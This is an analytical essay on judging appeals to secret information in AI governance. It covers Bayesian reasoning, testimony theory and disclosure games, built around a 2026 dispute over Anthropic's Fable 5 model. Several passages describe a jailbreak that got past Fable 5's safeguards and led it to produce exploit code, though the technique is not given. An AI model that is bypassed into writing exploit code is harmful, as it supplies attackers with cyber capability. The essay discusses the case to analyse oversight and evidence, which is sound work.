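# How outsiders should weigh appeals to secret information in AI governance disputes

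## What an appeal to secret information is, and what weighing it means

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

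The order rested on an appeal to secret information, which is a claim that a decision is justified by facts the speaker will not or is not allowed to disclose. A company that only keeps its source code secret makes no such appeal, because it isn't offering the code as a reason for anything. When someone does offer a hidden fact as a reason, an outsider, meaning anyone who must judge that reason without seeing the fact, has to decide how much weight to give it.

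Outsiders have only testimony to go on, meaning someone's say-so taken as a reason to believe it. It usually comes from an interested speaker, one who gains if the audience believes it. In June both sides were interested speakers. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", so critics could suspect the administration of pursuing a grudge. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted the risk that Washington could switch off its models among the obstacles to the sale.

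Statements about AI need not rely on secret information. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes "verifiable claims", which are statements that could turn out to be false and on which people can bring evidence to bear. It observes that airline passengers trust aircraft makers because of the laws, norms, technologies and institutions around flying, not because of publicity about safety. A passenger with only the manufacturer's word would be in the same position as an outsider faced with an appeal to secret information.

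### Why the facts stay hidden

Speakers in AI disputes give four main reasons for secrecy, which differ in who is denied the facts and for how long.

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. Officials with clearance can still see it, so someone other than the speaker can usually check. Trade secrets work similarly. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement can see a company's test results, and the dispute is then over what the evaluator may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes such a dispute, in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. A finding can be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, so a reader can't easily tell from the label "trade secret" why a company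 wants it withheld.

By contrast, the need to keep details from attackers can expire. The June dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers until the company blocks it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that by June 30 the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. By then it was also willing to describe the technique in outline. But a company that holds back a dangerous model also holds back what outsiders would need to test the danger. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, which left the public without a model to check Google's concerns against.

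Legal privilege protects communications such as a lawyer's advice so that people can speak frankly while they make up their minds. It does not depend on how dangerous the information is, so an outsider cannot infer from a document's privilege how alarming its contents are.

All four reasons are compatible with good faith. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that sharing the information that would show an AI system to be harmless to others may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. An honest speaker with excellent evidence can therefore give the same excuse as a speaker with none.

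### Who is judging, and what they can demand

The public's strongest tool against US government secrecy is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, then sued on September 1 to enforce the request. Allen (2026) set out its case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, with no oversight from anyone else.

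The reply came on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the White House withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, as exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Protect Democracy did receive a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. The index lists the framework itself, seven pages dated July 31, under three exemptions, which cover classified material, information that a separate statute keeps secret, and privileged communications inside the government. A reader cannot tell from the index whether the sensitive part is a paragraph about cyberweapons or a lawyer's doubts about the framework's legality. But the index does commit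 officials to the existence of a particular document with a title, a length and a date, which is more than most appeals to secrecy offer. The Act does not apply to private companies, so it gives citizens no right to their files.

A regulator can demand more, but only if a statute backs the demand. A government body whose access depends on a company's consent becomes an outsider again when that consent ends. In June, Anthropic listed the UK's AI Security Institute among the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards before launch. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that by September the company had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

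Forecasters, who put probabilities on events and are later judged on their accuracy, cannot demand information from anyone, but they can ask whether a claim is specific enough to turn out wrong. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. That phrase is too vague to score, unlike a claim such as "Fable 5 writes working attack code that older models cannot write", which could be shown to be false.

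### Three claims in one

Every appeal to secret information bundles together three claims:

1. The information exists (the existence claim).
2. It supports the fact that the speaker states (the support claim).
3. That fact justifies the decision (the justification claim).

An outsider who accepts or rejects the whole bundle of claims will go wrong, because a speaker can be right that secret information exists but wrong about what it justifies. The June dispute illustrates this well, since a fair amount of the hidden material came out within three weeks.

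The information existed. Researchers at Amazon had written a report on a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. Anthropic had an incentive to deny this, but it conceded on the first day that somebody had found a narrow jailbreak.

The two sides disagreed about what the information supported. Fortune (2026) reported from inside the talks that officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, while Anthropic called it simple and said other available models could do the same. Anthropic later disclosed that, in the Amazon report, Fable had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case had produced code showing how to exploit one. The company's June 12 statement had mentioned only that Fable had found minor, already known flaws and had left out the exploit code, so its readers got filtered evidence, accurate but incomplete and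 selected by a party to the dispute. But Anthropic also reported that every model on which it tried the exploit task produced the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. These are a company's tests of its own product. If they are right, the report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards but did not show that the gap gave users capabilities they could not get from other models.

This matters a great deal to whether the recall was justified, because pulling a model off the market reduces danger only by what that model adds to those already on sale. If half a dozen older systems can write the same exploit, withdrawing Fable achieves very little, even if the report was real. Anthropic also argued more broadly that, since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, a rule of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

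The government's case is stronger than it looks from the company's account. Amazon's researchers had found the vulnerability within three days of Fable's release on June 9. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. A cautious official could reasonably read a small early failure as a sign of larger ones to come. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added its new filter, which is consistent with the pressure having worked or with the alarm having been overdone. There was no agreed measure to settle the matter because, as Anthropic noted, governments have no common standard for when a jailbreak should prompt them to act. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use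 it and how easily one can find it. The idea is sensible, but a company that helps design the scale has an interest in how its own product scores.

The administration also relied on another hidden fact. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, the less restricted version, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar account from the White House. This fact needs its own three claims, and what Anthropic showed about older models has no bearing on it. It also fits the order better, because a ban on foreign nationals makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak that an American could use just as well, though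 export controls may simply have been the quickest legal tool available.

The justification claim can also hold when the support claim is weak, if the decision places little burden on anyone except the speaker. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a new model because the model had fallen short in safety tests. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, called the decision right but added that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

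### How far to move

Weighing an appeal means deciding how far to move from what one believed before hearing it. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is only that a speaker makes the appeal, and the claim is that the speaker has real evidence, meaning that the existence and support claims both hold.

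Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% probability that a speaker has real evidence, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that speakers with real evidence appeal to secret information 95% of the time, and speakers without it do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, so the appeal raises the odds to about 0.40, a probability of 28%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 such disputes, 20 speakers have real evidence and 19 of them make the appeal, while 80 have none and 48 of them make it anyway. Real evidence therefore backs 19 of the 67 appeals.

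Now suppose that speakers without evidence make the appeal only 10% of the time. The ratio becomes 9.5, and the number of empty appeals falls from 48 to 8. Of the 27 appeals, 19 are sound, so the outsider's belief rises to 70%. The outsider may hear the same words in both cases.

| How often speakers without evidence make the appeal | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 20% |
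| 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 44% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 70% |
| 1% | 95 | 96% |

How often such speakers make the claim without good evidence matters more than how confident they sound. If speakers with real evidence always made the appeal, the 28% would rise only to 29%. Confidence is informative only if people without evidence find it hard to fake, and a firm voice is easy to fake. Silence can be a stronger signal than an appeal. In the 60% case, 33 of the 100 speakers make no appeal and only one of them has real evidence, so an outsider who hears no appeal should lower their estimate that the speaker has such evidence from 20% to 3%.

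The same arithmetic applies when several officials defend the same decision. In June a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials felt they had "proof", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, relaying Politico. Multiplying in a new likelihood ratio for each official would be a mistake, because colleagues who would back the order whether the report was strong or weak add almost no evidence to the first official's statement.

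The 70% also does not apply to the decision itself. An outsider who thinks the stated fact, if true, has a 50% chance of justifying the decision should give the whole appeal a 35% chance of holding up. The decision might still be right for reasons outside the appeal.

The 60% and the 10% are invented. In a real dispute, the outsider has to estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false, based on how much a false claim would hurt the speaker and who could expose it. Anthropic's concession on June 12 that the jailbreak existed was strong evidence, because companies hardly ever admit to a jailbreak that does not exist. It nearly settled the question, since Anthropic was the party that most wanted the claim to be false. Anthropic's assurance that the jailbreak was harmless deserved much less weight, since a company with a dangerous one would probably have said the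 same. The assurance gained some weight on June 30, when Anthropic named the eight models that it said could reproduce the exploit, because Amazon had the report and could run the comparison itself.

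## What philosophers say about believing an interested witness

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from other people's testimony, and philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe it. Reductionists hold that a listener needs grounds for trusting a speaker that do not themselves rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists hold that a listener may trust a speaker without such grounds, unless there is reason for doubt. An appeal to secret information is difficult for both views because the speaker usually benefits from being believed and withholds the reasons for the claim.

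### Trust with grounds and trust by default

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives the classic reductionist argument in *Of Miracles*. He argues that people rely on witnesses only because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Experience also teaches them when reports tend not to match. Hume's warning signs include witnesses who contradict each other, are few in number, hesitate or insist too forcefully, or "have an interest in what they affirm".

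Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day reductionist, argues that listeners need grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion. The reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is that people report very reliably on their own taste in music and much less reliably on politics, so it makes little sense to ask whether testimony in general is trustworthy. If that is right, the ordinary honesty of most people is almost no evidence that officials who cite classified reports are telling the truth.

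Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that nature equips people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker should not be trusted. C. A. J. Coady later argued that listeners cannot meet the reductionist demand to check testimony independently before trusting it. A listener who checks Alice's word with Bill must then check Bill's word with Carly, until the chain runs in a circle or never ends. Nobody has time to confirm enough facts in person to avoid this. Anti-reductionists conclude that listeners have to start by trusting speakers, and stop when they meet a "defeater", a reason to think the statement false or the speaker unreliable.

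A traveller who asks a stranger for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks ahead seems justified in believing this, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Critics of reductionism cite such cases. But if the traveller asks which hotel is best, then learns that the stranger earns a commission from the one recommended, anti-reductionists no longer support trust by default. They want some further reason to believe the recommendation, which Fricker requires even when the speaker has no such interest. The two camps therefore largely agree about interested speakers.

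Reductionists and anti-reductionists differ more over hidden reasons. The stranger gave no reasons for the directions either, and anti-reductionists regard that as normal for testimony, so they don't think concealment alone is a ground for doubt. For Fricker's kind of reductionist, concealment removes one way of finding out whether the speaker is reliable, so the listener has to rely more on the others. The difference matters for a speaker with no visible stake, such as a security-cleared inspector who gains nothing either way. An anti-reductionist can believe the inspector unless something counts against the report, while a reductionist first asks how such inspectors have done in the past. The difference matters very little for the order of June 12, because both the government and Anthropic had a stake, and on either theory an outsider therefore needed evidence about the speakers.

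### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what evidence could help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other, when the novice cannot judge the subject alone. Some anti-reductionists think that a listener's belief can rest on the speaker's own evidence, even if the listener never sees it. Goldman replied that this does not help the novice choose between rivals, because the novice cannot consult a justification that only the speaker has. But a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

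Secrecy does the most damage to what an outsider can learn from the arguments. Goldman's novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but if one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice has some indication of who knows more. Secret information can make this indicator badly misleading, because a speaker who isn't allowed to disclose the facts will lose the exchange even if the facts support them. A reader judging the June 12 exchange this way would have favored Anthropic, which gave a detailed account but left out the exploit code. An outsider can still examine whatever isn't secret, such as whether the order fits the danger the speaker alleges.

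Agreement from others survives secrecy in principle, but most of it turns out to be worthless. Goldman showed why with the likelihood ratio. When a second speaker backs up a first, the rule is:

combined ratio = first speaker's ratio × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees with the guru whether a claim is true or false. The probability of agreement if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false, is therefore 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds for a colleague who sides with the first official 80% of the time in either case, because 0.80/0.80 is also 1.

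Suppose the first official's appeal has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, which raises an outsider's confidence that the evidence is real from 20% to 28%. Ten colleagues who would back the official whether or not the evidence was real leave that confidence at 28%. One reviewer from another agency who has read the file, and who would agree 90% of the time if the evidence were real and 30% if it were not, triples the odds and raises it to about 54%. So an outsider should count only the people who have seen the evidence and could have disagreed. A reviewer who would lose a security clearance by contradicting the official in public may add no more than the colleagues do, since the public would hear no objection in either case.

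Appraisals and credentials help less than they do in medicine or engineering. A doctorate in computer security is good evidence that its holder can interpret a report on a jailbreak, but no evidence that the report exists or that the holder is describing it candidly. A security clearance is permission to see documents, so it is even less useful as evidence of judgment. When Anthropic listed the UK's AI Security Institute among the testers of Fable's safeguards, outsiders learned that a competent body had examined them, but the listing was not a verdict published by the institute itself.

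A speaker's interests are the easiest thing for an outsider to see, since they are usually not part of the secret. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures give a rough sense of how much an interested speaker's favourable report should raise an outsider's confidence. Suppose that the two groups tested equally good drugs and that the nonprofit verdicts were right. Then of every 100 drugs in company studies, 38 deserved an unfavourable verdict and only 5 got one. The company studies therefore avoided an unfavourable conclusion for 33 of the 38 poor drugs, or 87%, and for all the good ones. The likelihood ratio of avoiding such a conclusion is 100% over 87%, or about 1.15, which would raise a reader's confidence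 in the drug from 62% to 65%. This calculation may overstate the companies' bias, because they may pay for trials mainly of drugs that already look promising. But the cancer researchers at least published their studies for others to read, and a speaker with a secret report is under less restraint than they were.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could not assess it, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. If someone's statements of this kind keep turning out right, a novice can infer that the person is an expert without having any expertise. Goldman added that the best tests have many possible answers, because people can more easily guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

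Outsiders never get to check many secret claims. The speaker often controls when the file is released, and has more reason to release files that support the original claim. Vague claims are also hard to check. An outsider who finds no record of a speaker's past claims being tested should not assume the speaker is reliable, but should look at how often similar speakers proved right when their secrets came out.

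### When evidence of evidence counts

All five sources bear on whether a speaker has good evidence. A listener must still get from "they have evidence for it" to "it is probably true". The philosopher Richard Feldman summed up this step as "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Someone who reads that cancer researchers have found strong evidence that a product is harmful should become more confident that it is, even without seeing the data.

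*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson 2011) shows that a simple version of the principle is false. In the example, someone draws a card at random from an ordinary deck of 52. John knows which card it is, and an outsider learns only that it is black. This raises the chance that the card is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, so the outsider has evidence that John knows it is the ace of spades. That knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13, because learning that the card is black ruled out two of the four aces and half of the other cards. The outsider therefore has evidence that John has a particular proof of an ace, but no evidence that the card is an ace.

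Tal and Comesaña's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* traces the problem to an ambiguity. Learning that the card is black makes one specific piece of evidence, that the card is the ace of spades, more likely. It doesn't make it more likely that John has any proof of an ace, because he has proof only if the card is an ace, and the chance of that is unchanged. The paper concludes that the principle should concern whether there is any evidence for the claim, not whether a particular item exists or a particular person has it.

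A variant by William Roche shows why it matters to leave the person out. Suppose John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black doubles the chance that John has proof of an ace, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the chance of an ace stays at 1 in 13. Something similar could happen with an agency that can detect only cyber dangers. Learning that a model specialises in code would make it more likely that the agency has proof of danger, but it would not make the model more likely to be dangerous if coding models are no more dangerous than others overall.

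The statement "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it did not rain" entails that evidence of rain exists, but it gives nobody a reason to believe it rained, so Tal and Comesaña also added a condition about defeaters. Under the revised principle, information that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim unless the same information also cancels that support.

Philosophers have not settled the exact wording of the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence. In *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, Eder and Brössel objected that the repaired version would count learning that a card is a spade as evidence of evidence that it is an ace. The objection seems to fail, because a true proof that the card is an ace exists only if it is an ace, and learning that it is a spade leaves the chance of an ace at 1 in 13. Their own proposal is more useful. They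 treat evidence of evidence as information about what some person is in a position to know, which is how most people treat a doctor who has looked at an X-ray.

Under the repaired principle, a speaker's statement that "we have evidence you cannot see" is normally some evidence for their claim, and a listener who gives it no weight is making a mistake. How much weight it deserves depends on two things that the speaker may leave out.

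Tal and Comesaña point out that some evidence for a claim is almost always available. Suppose John sees that a card drawn from a standard deck is the three of hearts. He then knows that the card is either an ace or the three of hearts. Four of the five cards that fit this description are aces, so taken alone it raises the chance of an ace from 1 in 13 to 4 in 5. John could truthfully announce that he has strong evidence of an ace while knowing that the card is not one. His evidence would be filtered, because he leaves out what he saw. "We have evidence" is much safer to believe when the speaker adds that nothing they hold points the other way, because a speaker in John's position would have to lie to say that.

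The other is how confident the evidence would make the listener if it were real. Suppose an outsider thinks a model has a 60% chance of being dangerous if an alarming report on it exists, and a 10% chance if there is none. With 20% confidence that the report exists, the chance of danger is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 20%. Assuming that an appeal bears on the danger only through the report, one that lifts confidence in the report to 70% raises the chance of danger to 45%. Absolute proof that the report exists would raise it to 60%, so officials who defend a decision by insisting that the report is real cannot raise it above 60% that way.

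Sometimes both sides have hidden evidence. Feldman described two detectives, one with evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with evidence against a suspect called Righty. If each learns what the other has and neither case is stronger, both should suspend judgment. An outsider who hears a government cite secret intelligence and a company cite unpublished tests may have to do the same.

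### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

So far, the speaker's word has been one reason to weigh among others. Some philosophers think the word of a genuine authority should replace those other reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. On her account, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and is "not simply added to them". Similarly, a driver at a red light may still be in a hurry but doesn't weigh that against the law.

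Raz argues for complete deference to an authority by comparing error rates. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, calls this the Track Record Argument. Suppose a person is wrong more often than the authority on some range of questions, and gives the authority's view extra weight without always following it. When the extra weight is enough to settle a question in the authority's favor, the person errs at the authority's rate. When it isn't, the person keeps their own answer and errs at their own, higher rate. Only complete deference brings the person's error rate down to the authority's.

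Zagzebski also compares people with rats. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, rats learn to always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to pick green on 75% of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The argument is sound on its own terms, but Raz limits it to cases where no other relevant information is available. Outsiders in AI disputes usually have some, since they can test older models, read the law, and notice who gains. They also rarely know how often the person asking for deference is wrong. Access to a secret file could help an official be right more often than the public, but it does not establish that the official is.

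Interest creates a further problem because Zagzebski's principle concerns what the authority believes, and an interested speaker may say something else. She also holds that the reason to defer does not depend on the content of the belief, so the follower would have just as much reason to believe the opposite if the authority did. That cannot be right for interested speakers, whose admissions deserve more belief than their reassurances, as Anthropic's admissions did in June.

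Lackey rejects the replacement view even for disinterested experts. Suppose a pastor whom a churchgoer regards as a moral authority announces that women are morally inferior to men. Under the replacement view, the churchgoer must set aside everything they know to the contrary, which leaves them no rational way to reject the claim. The view also protects closed groups, since a person raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that following the group serves them better than thinking for themselves. Lackey instead treats an expert as an adviser whose testimony should be weighed with other evidence. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she adds the danger of experts who exploit the people who defer to them.

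The replacement view still has defenders. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) argues that a version of it escapes Lackey's criticisms, and Hexsel defends a narrower version that allows disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. Their side's best argument is that listeners who weigh an expert's word against their own opinions do so with the same prejudices that produced those opinions. Someone who already dislikes the administration, or AI companies, will find it easy to discount whatever that side says about a secret file. Listeners can reduce this risk, while still using their own judgment, by deciding how much weight such claims deserve before they know who will make the next one.

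Lackey's adviser model fits appeals to secret information better than deference does, though the case for deference is stronger on some questions than on others. An outsider's hunch about what a classified report contains is worth very little, so the word of a speaker with a good track record should almost entirely replace it. The outsider has less reason to defer on whether the contents justify pulling a product from the market, because access to the report gives the speaker no special skill in judging costs, legality or fairness.

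### Justified secrecy and secrets nobody suspects

A speaker may be justified in keeping a secret and still be wrong about what it shows. But outsiders have reason to care whether the secrecy is justified, because that affects what they can infer from it. If disclosure would cause real harm, even an honest speaker would withhold the facts, so withholding them isn't evidence either way. If disclosure would harm nobody, honest speakers with strong evidence would mostly publish it, so a refusal counts against the claim.

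In *Secrets* (1982), Sissela Bok defines secrecy neutrally, as intentional concealment, and finds it legitimate in much of private life. She is far more demanding when secrecy combines with power, because those who hold both can escape the checks that apply to everyone else. She also argues that secrecy harms the judgment of the people who practise it, since it shuts out criticism. So a small group of officials who have discussed an alarming report only among themselves may be mistaken, even if an outsider can rule out lying.

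Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that democracies need some policies that would fail if they were public, but that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they cannot see. Thompson concludes that officials may keep a policy secret only if they justify the secrecy in public. Citizens can then debate whether that kind of information should stay hidden, without seeing the information itself. The White House's refusal to release its framework for testing AI models does not meet this standard. The Vaughn index names a legal exemption for each record but gives no argument for withholding it.

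*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about what is being kept from them. A secret is shallow when ordinary people know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what it is, and deep when a small group of officials hides even the secret's existence. Most secrets lie between these extremes, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know that the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they find out.

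An appeal to secret information always makes the secret shallower, because it reveals that the secret exists. Outsiders can then put a rough probability on what it contains, ask for an inspection, or go to court. They can't do any of this about a fact that has never occurred to them. In June, readers of Anthropic's first statement knew that somebody had found a jailbreak and could wonder how serious it was, but they had no particular reason to ask whether the model had also written exploit code. Protect Democracy could sue over the testing framework because the public already knew that the White House had one.

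## What models of strategic disclosure predict

To quantify the weight of an appeal to secret information, an outsider has to estimate how often speakers would make it without good evidence. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled this problem as a game in which the speaker chooses words to get something from the audience, and the audience knows this when it decides what to believe. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models of cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make freely and nobody can check, and models of verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. An appeal to secret information mixes the two, since the speaker withholds evidence and offers cheap talk in its place.

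### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A speaker who knows a number that the listener doesn't sends a message about it, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose the number is the danger of an AI system, from 0 for harmless to 1 for catastrophic, with every value equally likely. The listener is a regulator that wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so a danger of 0.6 calls for a strictness of 0.6. The speaker is a security agency that wants the restrictions stricter than that by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it gets and the strictness it wants.

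The agency can't credibly report exact numbers in this game. If the regulator took numbers at face value, an agency with a bias of 0.1 that knew the danger was 0.5 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the agency would then add 0.2. Whatever correction the regulator applies, the agency wants the regulator to arrive at a number slightly higher than the true one.

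A vague report can survive because the next message up is a long way off. Say the agency has two messages, "low" and "high", and sends "high" whenever the danger is above some cut c. The regulator responds to each with the average danger in its range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". An agency whose danger sits exactly at the cut must not care which message it sends, or agencies near the cut would switch. Its ideal strictness, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

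c + b = (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

At a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is 0.3, so a report of "low" produces a strictness of 0.15 and "high" produces 0.65. An agency that knows the danger is 0.2 would like a strictness of 0.3. It can exaggerate only by reporting "high", and the resulting 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it truthfully reports "low".

As the bias grows, the cut moves down, and at 0.25 it reaches 0. Every agency would then report "high" for every system, so the regulator should ignore the report. Smaller biases allow more messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, so the maximum is two messages at a bias of 0.1, three at 0.05 and seven at 0.01. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the original proof that such ranges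 exist and confirmed the theorem.

With no advice, a regulator sets the strictness at 0.5 and has an average squared error of 0.083. Even two coarse messages reduce that error to 0.031. The agency also does better on average when the regulator can learn from it, so even a biased speaker has a reason to want a reputation for candor.

The agency's "high" message covers 70% of the scale and its "low" message only 30%, so an agency that leans towards alarm conveys more when it reassures than when it warns. A company that leans towards reassurance conveys more when it admits a risk, which fits the weight that Anthropic's admission of a jailbreak deserved in June.

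In many AI disputes, the regulator must either allow a system onto the market or ban it. A speaker who wants the same decision whatever the facts can't inform the regulator, since it would send whichever message produced that decision. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) shows that in choices between two actions, talk can inform only if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Partial alignment can be enough. Suppose danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, a regulator wants a ban when it exceeds 0.5, and an agency wants one when it exceeds 0.2. Suppose also that each cares more about the decision the further the danger lies from its own threshold. If the agency requests a ban whenever it wants one, a request implies an average danger of 0.6, so the regulator should grant it. No request implies an average of 0.1. The regulator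 will ban some systems it would rather have allowed, but will do better than with no advice.

An outsider should therefore look for realistic circumstances in which the speaker would have kept quiet or said the opposite. A company that has halted one of its own releases, as OpenAI did in September 2026, has at least shown that it does not always favor release, while an agency that has never cleared anything has not shown that it ever would.

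A speaker who always wants the same outcome can sometimes be believed about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to purchase one and doesn't care which, so the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If the buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, learning which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agency that wants a bigger budget might be believable when it ranks cyberattacks above bioweapons, though not when it calls both urgent. The result is fragile, because if the seller had a small private preference for one good, the message could reflect that preference instead of the facts.

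Two informed speakers can also give each other a reason to tell the truth. In a result that Wolitzky describes, the listener responds to any disagreement between them with an action that both hate, so both report truthfully. Wolitzky adds that assuming such an action exists isn't necessarily realistic. In June the government and Anthropic described the same Amazon report differently, and the public had no way to punish both.

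### Why silence should unravel

If speakers could prove what they say, the prediction would change completely. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples who can label a box truthfully or leave it blank, but can't lie. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. They infer that a blank box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number.

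Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens when evidence varies in strength. Suppose the strength of a speaker's evidence is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each speaker wants the audience to think their evidence is as strong as possible. If the audience assumed that silent speakers had evidence of average strength, 0.5, everyone with stronger evidence would publish. The remaining silent speakers would then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only speakers with no evidence stayed silent.

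That logic depends on conditions that secret claims rarely meet, so outsiders cannot treat every undisclosed report as worthless. The audience must know that the speaker has the information, and anyone must be able to check a disclosure easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. "National security threat", the phrase officials used in June, is also too vague. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result as Grossman for audiences who can detect that something is missing. Readers of Anthropic's first statement could not detect this, because nothing in it hinted at the exploit code. Audiences must also be suspicious enough to assume the worst, and in laboratory tests many are not.

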